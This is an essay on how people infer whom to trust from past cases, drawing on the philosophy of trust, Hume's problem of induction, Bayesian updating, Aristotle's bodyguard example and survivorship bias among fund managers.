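# Inferring Whom and What to Trust from a Few Examples or a Track Record

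## How cases are used to support a rule of trust

People mostly decide whom to rely on by looking at past cases. A patient picks a surgeon because two friends recovered well. A bank lends to someone because of their credit history. After one travelling contractor cheats a town, the town stops hiring contractors from out of state. Each draws a trust rule from past events. A trust rule is a general policy of relying, or not relying, on a party or a class of parties for a kind of task. The party may be a person, a firm, a government or a machine.

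The cases come in several forms. A track record is one party's recorded successes and failures over a series of occasions. An exemplary case is a single case that someone offers to show what a whole class is like, such as the townspeople's cheating contractor. A reputation is what others believe about a party because of its past conduct, whether or not they saw that conduct, so it is often a secondhand track record with most of the detail missing.

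### Relying and trusting

To rely on something is, roughly, to plan on its happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the philosopher Richard Holton's account, on which people who rely on an event work around the supposition that it will occur, though they may have doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives two examples of reliance in this sense. People rely on a chair not to give way and on the temperature not to drop by 20 degrees.

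Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, and they look for the difference in what happens when things go wrong. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, but only a person can betray them, a point that goes back to a 1986 paper by Annette Baier. *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) retells a stock example about Immanuel Kant, whose habits were supposedly so regular that neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had overslept, the neighbours would have had the wrong time but no grievance against him, since they relied on him without trusting him.

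Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Baier thought trust was reliance on the other's good will. Katherine Hawley thought it required a commitment from the other party. On her view, someone who eats a colleague's surplus lunch every day has no grounds for complaint when the surplus stops, unless the colleague had in some way undertaken to bring it. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) holds that a robot can disappoint its users, and that people who treat it as a reliable tool are only relying on it. A trust rule needs only reliance, so it can cover machines whether or not they can be trusted in the full sense. It can also cover parties that the person following the rule distrusts. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students,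 one participant called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nothing else to ask at two in the morning.

For weighing evidence, the distinction between competence and willingness matters more than the dispute over betrayal. A trusted party needs both, and can easily have one without the other. A devoted nephew may be a hopeless driver, and a brilliant accountant may be a thief. A long run of good work is fairly direct evidence of skill at that work, but weaker evidence of good will, since the same conduct can come from affection, professional pride or fear of being caught. Edward Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, imagines a bank teller who hates a particular customer and would probably harm that customer in some other setting, but who takes the job seriously. Years of correct deposits would give the customer good grounds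 for handing this teller another cheque, but poor grounds for asking the teller to mind the customer's house.

### Trusting a stranger's word

Edward Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that trust does not have to wait for a track record. Someone who tells another person something does more than give evidence. The speaker also invites trust, and a hearer who understands the invitation thereby gains a reason to believe what is said, though other knowledge may override it. Hinchman supports this with a case in which a man visibly wants to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon. If he treats her words as no reason at all to believe it, he slights her. He does not slight her if he merely doubts her watch, or if he overheard her telling someone else.

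The later paper adds an analogy with a clock, which is reliable as soon as a repairer fixes it, even before it has run properly for a week. A speaker whose dispositions have changed can likewise be trustworthy immediately, despite a history of error or lying, so it can be reasonable to trust a speaker with no good record. Hinchman does not think that trust justifies itself, though. The philosopher Paul Faulkner had argued that trusting a speaker gives the speaker a reason to be truthful, and that the hearer's trust can therefore be a reason to believe what the speaker says. Hinchman replies that the speaker has to be reliable in fact, and that Faulkner's view would let hearers conjure up reasons they do not have. Similarly, holding a loose cord in place may keep a clock running, but it is not evidence of the time.

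This seems right about single conversations, and it explains why people ask strangers for directions without first checking whether they are reliable. It is less helpful to someone choosing a policy on whom to trust. One can open a clock and inspect its mechanism, but Hinchman concedes that one cannot do the same with a speaker. A swindler also invites trust in the same way as an honest stranger. When the stakes are high, people who cannot inspect the mechanism go back to looking at conduct.

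### Two inferences

People can use past conduct to support a trust rule in two ways, which they often fail to distinguish. They can predict a party's future conduct from that same party's past conduct. For example, if a surgeon has done an operation well 200 times, the next one will probably go well. They can also generalize from one or a few parties to a whole class. For example, if an excellent surgeon trained at a certain hospital, they might conclude that surgeons from that hospital are good.

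The distinction matters because the same evidence can be ample for a prediction about one party but thin for a conclusion about a class. Two hundred operations are a large sample of one surgeon's work, but they cover only one of the hospital's surgeons, and another 200 by the same surgeon would not change that. A prediction about one party fails if the party changes or if the next task is unlike the earlier ones. A conclusion about a class can fail even if nobody changes, because the members differ from one another. The crudest way to reach a conclusion about a class is simple enumeration, inferring that all members have a trait because every member observed so far has it, and people have criticized this method for about as long as they have studied logic.

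People also reason in the opposite direction, from a class to a single party. Anyone judging a newcomer with no record has to start from how parties of that sort usually behave. The reference class is the set of cases in which one places a new case to predict it, and the base rate is how common the trait or outcome is in that class, before counting any evidence about the case itself. The choice of class can outweigh everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, picked at random from the Americans alive on 1 January 2000. The chance that Doe died during that year was about 0.9%, but for a Doe aged 75 or over it was about 8.2%. A Doe of that age belongs to both classes and to countless others, such as smokers or Ohioans, each with its own rate.

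Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability, although many treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. In practice, it involves a trade-off, because a narrower class resembles the new case more closely but usually contains fewer cases to count.

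### Hume's problem

All of these steps go from observed cases to unobserved ones, and in 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any such step. Bread has nourished people so far, but expecting the next loaf to do so assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove that assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change and that something just like snow will taste of salt. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience relies on it, so the proof would be circular. Hume concluded that habit, not argument, carries the mind from past to future. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* surveys more than two centuries of replies, from Kant's onward, none of which has settled the matter.

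As a philosopher, Hume wanted to see the foundation for learning from experience, but he did not recommend that anybody stop doing it. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote. His doubt applies equally to every inference from experience, so it doesn't help someone choose between a surgeon with 200 successful operations and one with two. An older article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, calls the question of what distinguishes good inductions from bad ones the characterization problem, and judges that it has interesting partial answers but no rewarding general one.

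Hume noticed two of the things a partial answer has to cover. He observed that eggs look as alike as anything can, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same, so outward similarity is not enough. He also observed that people draw a conclusion from a hundred uniform instances that they would not draw from one, although each of the hundred is no different from the one. He said he could not imagine what reasoning could account for this.

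### Updating on a record

Probability theory offers an account of why number matters, on condition that one grants it some assumptions of the kind Hume was questioning. The central idea is Bayesian updating, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes. One starts with a probability for a claim and, on learning some evidence, replaces it with the probability that the claim had conditional on that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives this as a requirement of rationality. The sums are easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

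$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if trustworthy})}{P(\text{evidence, if not})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the party is trustworthy divided by its probability if the party is not.

Suppose an AI company makes promises about how it will test its systems. The company is invented because real AI companies' promises are harder to score. Assume that every developer is either reliable and keeps 95% of its promises, or unreliable and keeps 60%, and that this one is initially equally likely to be either. It keeps three promises and then breaks one.

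| Event | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "reliable" | Probability of "reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 50% |
| First promise kept | 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Second promise kept | 1.58 | 2.51 | 71% |
| Third promise kept | 1.58 | 3.97 | 80% |
| Fourth promise broken | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 | 0.50 | 33% |

One broken promise outweighs three kept ones. Reliable and unreliable developers both usually keep their promises, so a kept promise is only weak evidence that a developer is reliable. A broken promise is much stronger evidence against it, because unreliable developers break promises eight times as often (40% against 5%). The three kept promises together multiplied the odds that the developer is reliable by about four, and the breach divides those odds by eight. The developer would have to keep five more promises to bring the probability that it is reliable back to 80%.

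A single breach counts heavily against a party only when trustworthy parties hardly ever commit one. If reliable parties kept only 75% of their promises, each kept promise would multiply the odds of reliability by 1.25 and a breach would multiply them by 0.625. The same history would then leave the probability of "reliable" at 55%, slightly above where it began.

The starting probability matters as much as the record. If only one developer in ten were reliable, three kept promises would raise the probability that a developer is reliable from 10% to only about 31%. Someone who put it at 80% because of the unbroken record would be ignoring the base rate, a common error called the base-rate fallacy.

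The probability that the developer is reliable does not settle whether to rely on it, either. The breach lowers the chance that it keeps its next promise from about 88% to about 72%, which is still fairly high because in this example even unreliable developers keep most of their promises. Whether 72% is good enough depends on the stakes, meaning what the parties can gain or lose on that occasion by keeping or betraying trust. It may be enough for a promised publication date, but it is plainly too low for a promise on which lives depend.

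Russell Hardin described rational trust as a rough estimate that one corrects as new evidence comes in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that people who trust this way never trust anyone completely. The objection may be fair for marriages and friendships, but it is much weaker when applied to a bank, or to a member of the public deciding how far to trust a company's assurances.

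### Four questions to put to a case

When someone cites past cases to support a rule of trust, a listener can ask how similar the new case is to the past ones, how the past ones were chosen, how many there are, and whether the party knew it was being judged.

Judging whether cases are similar depends on the choice of reference class. Using the table means assuming that the fourth promise is the same sort of thing as the first three. If the first three were easy to keep and the fourth would require the developer to give up a product launch, Hume's remark about the eggs applies, and the old rates may not hold.

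The strength of the evidence also depends on how someone chose the cases. Suppose the developer has made ten promises and its press office publishes a list of three that it kept. An unreliable developer could produce such a list about 99% of the time, so the list is almost no evidence of reliability, even though it describes the same three events as the first rows of the table. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases come to notice depends on how they turned out.

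A prediction about one party requires counting occasions, while a conclusion about a class requires counting parties. The cases also have to be independent. If a developer kept three promises through one decision by one manager, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and multiplying by 1.58 three times would overstate their weight.

Finally, a party that knows others are judging it has a reason to behave well that may vanish when they stop. Hinchman mentions a research assistant who does a professor a small favour while depending on that professor for a letter of recommendation. The favour is weak evidence of what the assistant would do if no letter were at stake. In the developer's case, if an unreliable developer takes care to keep 95% of the promises that outsiders check, exactly as a reliable one does, each checked promise has a likelihood ratio of 1. A record of such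 promises, however long, then does not change the odds that the developer is reliable.

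## Aristotle's tyrants and the argument from example

Greek cities sometimes had to decide whether to trust a popular politician with armed men. Aristotle used one such decision in *On Rhetoric* to explain how people argue from cases. He imagines a speaker warning that a certain Dionysius, who has asked for a bodyguard, is plotting to become tyrant. (A Greek tyrant was a man who had seized sole power outside the constitution, whether or not he ruled cruelly.) The speaker points out that Peisistratus of Athens and Theagenes of Megara each asked for a guard while plotting, and made himself tyrant once he had it. The audience knows about both men but does not yet know why Dionysius wants his guard.

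Aristotle calls this form of argument *paradeigma*, "example", and treats it as the orator's version of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that an example goes from one particular case to a similar one of the same kind, while other inductions go from many particular cases to a general statement.

### The steps

In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle analyses an argument with the same structure as the bodyguard argument. A speaker argues that it would be bad for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes, because Thebes did badly out of a war with its own neighbour, Phocis.

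| Step | The war | The bodyguard |
|---|---|---|
| Known case | Thebes fought its neighbour Phocis, and this was bad for Thebes | Peisistratus asked for a bodyguard, and he was plotting tyranny |
| Unstated rule | Fighting neighbours is bad | Whoever asks for a bodyguard is plotting tyranny |
| New case | If Athens fights Thebes, it fights a neighbour | Dionysius is asking for a bodyguard |
| Conclusion | Fighting Thebes would be bad for Athens | Dionysius is plotting tyranny |

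The last two steps are deductive, since the conclusion follows if the rule holds and the new case falls under it. All the risk is in the step from the known case to the rule. Adding Theagenes as a second case makes that step a little less risky, but it is still a generalization from a few cases. Aristotle notes that a full induction draws on every particular case and stops at the general statement, while an argument from example draws on only some cases and then applies the result to somebody new.

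Aristotle describes the whole argument as reasoning "from part to part", meaning from one member of a class to another. Scholars disagree about whether it uses the rule in the second row, and Üstünel Keyinci (2014) sets out the dispute in *Aristoteles’in Paradeigma Anlayışı ve Cicero’nun Retorikteki Kullanımına Etkisi*, a Turkish article on Aristotle and Cicero. William Benoit reads "part to part" as shorthand for going up from part to whole and down again, so the argument needs the generalization even if the speaker never states it. Gerard Hauser takes the phrase literally and argues that the mind groups like with like, so a listener passes straight from Peisistratus to Dionysius. Hauser grants that a formally valid argument would need the rule, but doubts that Aristotle thought formal validity was the point of a speech.

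A later chapter on refutation supports Benoit's view. In it, Aristotle describes arguments from example as going from similar cases to a general proposition and then deducing a particular conclusion from it. Hauser may still be right about what happens in a listener's head, but anyone checking the argument has to write the general proposition down, because it is the only premise that can be false when all the reported facts are true.

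### A rule and its converse

Translations of the *Rhetoric* disagree about the direction of Aristotle's rule. George Kennedy's has "one plotting tyranny seeks a guard", and J. H. Freese's older version, on Perseus, agrees. W. Rhys Roberts's reverses it: "a man who asks for a bodyguard is scheming to make himself a despot". Roberts seems to have tidied the logic, since the conclusion about Dionysius requires his version. The historical cases fit Kennedy's version better. If every tyrant the audience can name once asked for a guard, that is decent evidence that plotters ask for guards, but it doesn't show how many of the people who ask for guards are plotting.

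A rule can be true while its converse, which swaps the rule's two halves, is false. In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle describes the mistake of inferring the converse from the rule. Rain makes the ground wet, so people who see wet ground assume that it has rained. Orators who want to prove that a man is an adulterer point out that he dresses smartly or wanders about at night, as adulterers do, although many innocent men do the same. Oddly, Aristotle does not raise this objection to the argument about the bodyguard.

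Aristotle, however, counts the bodyguard argument among arguments about matters that could be otherwise, not among proofs. He says that a contrary case defeats such an argument only by showing that its conclusion is not inevitable. Discussing arguments from probability, he adds that judges reason badly if they dismiss an accusation merely because it is not certain, since they should also consider what is likely. Invented figures can illustrate how likely it is that Dionysius is plotting. Suppose a Greek historian had recorded the intentions of 200 leading politicians.

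| | Asked for a bodyguard | Did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting tyranny | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not plotting | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

In this table 90% of the plotters asked for a guard, so Kennedy's version of the rule is nearly true. Yet only 18 of the 54 politicians who asked were plotting. Most of the others were presumably afraid of being murdered, a reasonable fear in Greek politics. The request is still evidence of a plot, because plotters are 4.5 times as likely to make it as other politicians (90% against 20%). It raises the probability of a plot from the base rate of 10% to 33%. If only 4 of the politicians who were not plotting had asked, instead of 36, that probability would be 18 out of 22, or 82%.

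The deciding number is therefore the 36, which the speaker never mentions. Peisistratus and Theagenes both belong with the 18 in the top left cell, as would any other tyrant the speaker added. Naming all 18 would not change the answer, because a longer list of tyrants doesn't show how many men received a guard, served their city and went home. Those men are also harder to find, because historians had less reason to write about them. Aristotle's own example comes from the same cell as the other tyrants. He probably meant the elder Dionysius of Syracuse, who became tyrant in 405 BC, about two decades before Aristotle was born, so his readers would have known that the warning had been right.

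### Refusing the guard

A one-in-three chance that a man is plotting is a poor reason to call him a traitor, but it may be a good reason to refuse him a bodyguard. An honest man who is refused may be killed, but if a plotter is given a guard, the citizens may lose their say in government for a generation. A rule of giving nobody a private guard could therefore be sensible even if two thirds of the people refused were innocent. A city can also compromise, for example by limiting the size of the guard. Aristotle mentions in his *Politics* that when Dionysius made his request, somebody advised the Syracusans on how large a guard to give him.

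Another story about a bodyguard, in Book II of the *Rhetoric*, does not depend on motive. When the people of Himera had made Phalaris their military dictator and were about to vote him a guard, the poet Stesichorus told them a fable. A horse asked a man to help it take revenge on a stag that had spoiled its pasture. The man agreed on condition that the horse let him bridle and mount it, and the horse became his slave. Stesichorus told the citizens that they had already accepted the bridle by making Phalaris dictator, and that voting him a guard would let him mount them.

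Stesichorus is warning about what Phalaris would be able to do, whatever he currently intends. This seems the better of the two arguments, because an honest man with a private army can change his mind, or die and leave the army to someone else. A city that considers how much power it would be granting also does not have to guess which applicants are lying. The fable itself proves nothing, because Stesichorus made it up. Aristotle counts fables as a kind of example and recommends them for popular audiences because they are easy to invent, but he thinks real events are more useful to a political speaker, since the future mostly resembles the past.

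His example from real events also concerns power. The argument is that Darius and Xerxes of Persia each seized Egypt before crossing the Aegean to attack Greece, so the Greeks must stop the present king from taking it. Two invasions are a small sample, but a listener who knows that Egypt supplied ships to the Persian fleet has a reason to expect the pattern to continue, which the two cases alone would not provide.

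Aristotle's advice on how many examples to use depends on whether the speaker has already argued from general premises. He tells speakers to do that first if they can, and to add examples afterwards, as witnesses. One example is then enough, just as one good witness is enough. A speaker who puts the examples first needs many, because the audience has to infer the rule from the cases alone.

This advice is about persuading people, but it also makes some sense as advice about evidence. If there is independent reason to believe a rule, a single case can show that the mechanism operates in practice; otherwise, the cases are the only evidence for the rule. A striking case placed after a weak argument may feel like confirmation of it. The speaker also chooses which cases to present, so an audience told only about Peisistratus will not learn about the other 36.

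### Whether the cases are alike

In the chapter on refutation, Aristotle recommends that an opponent who cannot find enough contrary cases argue that the present case, or its circumstances, differ from the earlier ones. The Romans who took up his theory gave this reply a good deal of attention.

Cicero's early handbook *De inventione* illustrates the method with a conversation from a lost dialogue by Aeschines, a follower of Socrates. Aspasia, the companion of the Athenian statesman Pericles, asks Xenophon's wife whether she would prefer her neighbour's gold jewellery to her own if the neighbour's were finer. She says she would, and gives the same answer about clothes. Aspasia then asks whether she would prefer the neighbour's husband if he were the better man, and she blushes. Xenophon gives similar answers about a horse and a farm, but falls silent when Aspasia asks about a better wife.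 Aspasia concludes that since each of them wants the best possible spouse, each should try to be one.

Cicero calls this *inductio*. According to *Socratic induction in Plato and Aristotle*, he meant getting someone to accept a doubtful proposition by first getting them to accept uncontroversial ones that resemble it. He also advised the questioner to hide where the early questions were heading. That is useful to an advocate, but it suggests that the method works partly because people agree to a likeness before they know what will depend on it.

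Some 180 years later, the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian repeated the case of Dionysius and Peisistratus in *Institutio Oratoria* as a parallel that applies in full. Elsewhere in the work (Perseids text), he was more careful, warning that a new ship is more useful than an old one but the same is not true of friends, and that people praise a woman for being generous with her money but not with her embraces. In both comparisons, a shared word hides a difference between the things compared. Quintilian thought that Xenophon's wife was trapped by her first answer. She should have said that she would like her own jewellery to be as fine as her neighbour's. She could then have said without blushing that she would like her own husband to be as good as the neighbour's.

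The Florentine statesman Francesco Guicciardini went further in his *Ricordi*, a set of private maxims that he finished in 1530. He had governed cities for the popes and had watched his contemporaries, including his friend Machiavelli, draw lessons for Florence from ancient Rome. He wrote that judging by examples is very misleading, because unless the cases match in every respect, a tiny difference can lead to very different results. He compared expecting another city to behave like Rome to expecting a donkey to run like a horse.

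Taken strictly, this would rule out learning anything from the past, since no two cases match in every respect. Guicciardini can hardly have meant that, as he spent his last years writing a history of Italy. His own remedy was a good eye for the differences that matter, which is little help to people who lack one.

### Bacon's exclusions and Mill's question

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and Lord Chancellor, wanted a procedure that did not depend on a good eye. In his *Novum Organum* (1620) he called simple enumeration childish. It usually relies on too few cases, and on whichever ones happen to be at hand, and a single contrary instance can overturn the result. (He also retold an ancient story about shipwreck survivors to show how people overlook the cases that went the other way.)

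His alternative was to look for contrary instances on purpose. To find out what heat is, he listed things that are hot, such as sunlight, similar things that are not hot, such as moonlight, and things whose heat varies in degree. He could then rule out any proposed explanation that was present without heat or missing from something hot, and treat whatever remained as the best candidate. Light, for example, cannot be the essence of heat, because moonlight is bright but cold.

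Applying this to bodyguards would mean looking for politicians who resembled Peisistratus and received a guard but stayed within the law. A citizen could then ask what was different about them. Perhaps the assembly paid the guards, or appointed them for a single year. The tyrant speech doesn't include this comparison, which would help identify Guicciardini's "tiny differences". However, the comparison can only exclude explanations that somebody has thought to list. It also needs a fair number of near misses, and the surviving record of early Greek politics may not contain many.

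Bacon's complaint does not explain why counting sometimes works very well. In his *System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a complete induction, while in other cases huge numbers of agreeing instances, with no known exception, do little to establish a universal rule. When a competent chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, people accept after one experiment that all samples will behave the same way. Yet all the sightings of black crows would not outweigh the word of one reliable witness who had caught a grey one in some unexplored region. Mill thought that anyone who could answer this question would have solved the problem of induction.

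Part of the answer is arithmetic. A run of a thousand black crows is certain if all crows are black, but it would also happen about 37% of the time if only 999 in every 1,000 were. Seeing the run therefore multiplies the odds of "all" against "999 in 1,000" by only about 2.7. With the chemist's substance, hardly anyone believes beforehand that one sample in a thousand behaves differently, so there is no such alternative to rule out.

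What someone may conclude from a case thus depends on how uniform they expect the class to be. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the members of a class either all have some trait or all lack it, with no idea which, and otherwise expects half of them to have it. After the observer sees one member, the next is 95% likely to match it. If the observer is only 10% sure that the class is uniform, the likelihood of a match is 55% after one case and 65% after three that agree.

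### Birds, tribes and metals

Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known island. There they find a blue bird, the shreeble, that nests in a eucalyptus tree; an obese, brown-skinned man of the Barratos tribe; and a rare element, floridium, that burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. Some students read about one specimen of each, and others about three or twenty that all shared the same properties. They then guessed what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos men or floridium samples would have each property.

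The most common answer was 100% for both properties of floridium and for the tribe's skin colour, even after a single case. Students were more cautious about obesity and about the bird's colour and nesting. Their estimates for these after twenty cases were generally lower than their estimates for the other properties after one. Extra cases clearly raised the estimates for obesity, but the effect was weaker for the bird's colour and could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

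The students also explained their guesses, and their explanations fit Mill's puzzle closely.

| Property | Students who called the class uniform | Their average estimate | Students who called it varied | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

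(The remaining answers mostly restated the evidence.) In the two rows about the tribe, the students saw the same men, but would generalize from one man's skin colour and not from his weight. A class is uniform with respect to a particular property, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is uniform in general.

Nisbett and colleagues conclude that beliefs about uniformity are a large part of the answer to Mill. The experiment shows that people use such beliefs sensibly, but it could not show that the beliefs were true, since the island does not exist. There is evidence that people get them wrong in a predictable direction. Quattrone and Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a young man choosing, for instance, between rock and classical music, and asked what a hundred others from his university would choose. Students generalized more readily when they believed he came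 from the other university. Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with Michigan students, telling some that the men on film attended Michigan and others that they attended Ohio State. They found a difference of similar size, though it was only marginally significant in their smaller sample.

The likely explanation is that people know how much members of their own group differ, but are free to assume that outsiders are all alike. This bias is unfortunate when people are deciding whom to trust. A town that stops hiring out-of-state contractors because one cheated would probably keep hiring local ones after a local fraud, because the townspeople know that local contractors vary.

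People can also forget that experiences of the same kind vary. In another of the 1983 studies, students advised a school leaver whose friends liked one college and disliked another, but who had formed the opposite impression on a one-day visit to each. 74% told him to follow his own impression. When the story added that he had picked at random which classes and places to visit, only 56% did. Picking at random made his visits better samples, so it should have made the students more likely to trust his impression, but it apparently reminded them that a day on a campus is only a sample.

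### Norton's material theory

If inferences from a few examples depend so much on expected uniformity, that expectation needs a justification. The philosopher of science John Norton gave one in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He compares two arguments. One infers that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other infers that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The first argument is excellent and the second is bad, though they have the same form, so Norton concludes that form is not what makes an induction good. The bismuth inference is good because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. No such fact supports the wax inference, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. On this view there is no universal rule of induction, and each inference must be justified by facts about the things in question.

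Critics object that this only moves the problem. Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, so their induction had to be justified by some further fact, which they must also have learned by induction, and so on without end. Norton replied at more length in a 2014 paper, *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*. He argues that the regress seems fatal only if we assume that each piece of knowledge must rest on a more general one. In practice, particular findings support one another, as those of chemistry and atomic physics do. He also argues that Hume's circle depends on a universal rule that has to justify itself, and Norton's theory has no universal rules.

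A sceptic could answer that a system of false beliefs might be just as coherent, and Norton's reply probably would not have satisfied Hume. But a citizen deciding whether to grant a bodyguard has a smaller problem, and the theory helps with it. On this theory, the citizen should look for a fact that would link asking for a guard to plotting, and distrust the inference if there is none.

### How uniform are rulers and companies?

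It is hard to find such a fact about the motives of rulers. People seek power and armed protection for many reasons, and they have strong incentives to conceal the bad ones. In their motives, politicians who ask for a bodyguard are therefore more like samples of wax than samples of bismuth. The effects of a bodyguard are more uniform, because armed men who answer to one person give that person the means of coercion, whether in Athens or Megara. This is another reason to prefer Stesichorus's argument to the speech about Dionysius. The effects still depend on the guard's size and weapons, since a dozen men with clubs give a ruler less power than an army would.

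The law or the market also makes companies nearly alike in some respects. A company that cannot pay its debts will sooner or later fail, and an observer can learn what happens to its unsecured creditors from a few cases and some knowledge of the law. Companies differ much more in how honestly they treat customers, which depends on their owners, managers and habits, so scandals at three companies are weak evidence about a fourth.

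A rule about companies is better supported when it concerns a situation that puts the same pressure on all of them. If every firm in an industry counts its own accidents, loses business when the count is high and faces no inspection, a few cases of undercounting may be good grounds for doubting the whole industry's figures. The shared pressure makes firms behave alike, as shared chemistry makes samples of bismuth behave alike, though less reliably, since some managers will resist it. The rule depends on these conditions, so once inspectors begin to check the counts, it needs new evidence.

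## Shipwreck survivors and fund managers: records seen because they succeeded

Examples can be one-sided because a speaker leaves some out, as when he lists only the politicians who became tyrants, but often the failures are already out of sight. In Book III of Cicero's *De natura deorum* ("On the Nature of the Gods"), a dialogue of 45 BC, a sceptic named Cotta argues against the belief that the gods look after people. He tells a story about Diagoras, a Greek poet known as "the Atheist", who was visiting Samothrace, an island whose gods supposedly protected sailors. A friend showed Diagoras the many painted tablets left by people who had prayed in a storm and reached harbour, and asked whether these did not prove that the gods cared. Diagoras replied that nobody had painted the ones who drowned.

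### What the tablets leave out

The friend was in effect recommending that sailors caught in a storm trust a vow to the gods. Even if every tablet was an honest report, the tablets gave this rule almost no support. Suppose that storms caught 1,000 sailors, that 800 of them made vows, and that 400 of those 800 survived and put up tablets. Whether the vows helped depends partly on how many of the other 200 sailors survived, and the temple would have 400 tablets whatever that number was. If 100 of them survived, the vows apparently made no difference. If only 20 did, the vows appear to have saved lives. If 160 did, the vows appear to have done harm, perhaps because sailors stopped bailing to pray.

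Diagoras mentioned only the drowned, but survivors who never prayed are missing too, because they had no vow to repay. Cicero's next story does include a comparison. On a rough voyage, frightened passengers told Diagoras that the storm served them right for letting him aboard. He pointed to other ships struggling in the same weather and asked whether they thought he was on those too.

In aphorism 46 of the *Novum Organum*, Bacon wrote that people who have adopted an opinion gather whatever supports it and neglect or explain away contrary instances, even when these are more numerous. He retold the story to illustrate this. In his version, the question is about those who drowned *after making their vows*. Cicero presumably meant this too but did not write it, according to a note in the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests in medicine.

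A visitor to Samothrace with no opinions, who studied every tablet with equal care, would have been misled as badly as the biased observer Bacon describes, because only survivors' cases reached the temple. Bacon's diagnosis therefore does not quite fit the story. The problem is a selection effect, usually called survivorship bias when failures drop out of view because they failed.

### One perfect record among 1,024

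Investors face the same problem when they choose someone to manage their money. Suppose that 1,024 fund managers have no skill, and that each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. After one year about 512 of them have beaten it, after two years about 256 have done so twice, and after ten years one manager, on average, has a perfect record. The chance that at least one manager has a perfect record is

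$$1 - \left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 63\%.$$

An investor who picked one of these managers in advance would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing ten wins in a row. A salesman who looks through all 1,024 records afterwards will probably find a manager with ten wins. Both could truthfully report that a manager beat the market ten years running, but only the investor's report would be surprising if nobody had any skill.

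Suppose an investor considers two views of the industry equally likely. On the first, no manager has skill. On the second, half of them do, and a skilled manager beats the market in 70% of years. Any particular manager then starts with a 25% chance of being skilled.

| What the investor learns | Probability if nobody is skilled | Probability if half are skilled | Likelihood ratio | Chance that this manager is skilled |
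|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager picked beforehand won ten years running | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 | 91% |
| A salesman searched all 1,024 records and found ten straight wins | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 | 59% |

The gap between 91% and 59% arises only because the investor is unsure how common skill is. An investor who knew that half of all managers were skilled would put the chance at 97% in both cases, because ten wins are equally good evidence of a manager's skill no matter how the investor came to hear of that manager. But real investors do not know how common skill is, and a famous record may be their main reason for thinking that it exists at all.

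The even chance in this example is generous. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, May 2026), Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that 79% of American funds investing in large companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in 2025, and 65% in 2024. If unskilled managers won only 35% of the time, the probability that at least one of 1,024 would have a perfect decade would be about 3%. A perfect decade would then be impressive even if someone had searched all 1,024 records to find it. But people who admire a manager seldom require a perfect record, or choose the ten years in advance.

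### Funds that closed and funds that nobody saw

Investment companies close funds that do badly, or merge them into better ones. Ganti and colleagues ranked American share funds by their returns over the five years to December 2020 and followed them for five more. Of the 459 funds in the bottom quarter, 23% closed or merged, against 10% of the 458 in the top quarter. Someone who looked up the earlier returns of only the funds still open at the end of 2025 would therefore miss about 106 from the bottom quarter and 45 from the top. The bottom quarter would make up 22.5% of the funds they saw instead of 25%. This distortion is modest but can grow as more weak funds close.

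Some companies also start several funds privately, run them for a trial period and then open some of them to the public, a practice called incubation. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5%, after adjusting for risk. Once open to the public, they attracted more money than other funds but lost their advantage. Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. The firm publicized that fund heavily and investors put in more than $2 billion, but its results as a public fund were mediocre.

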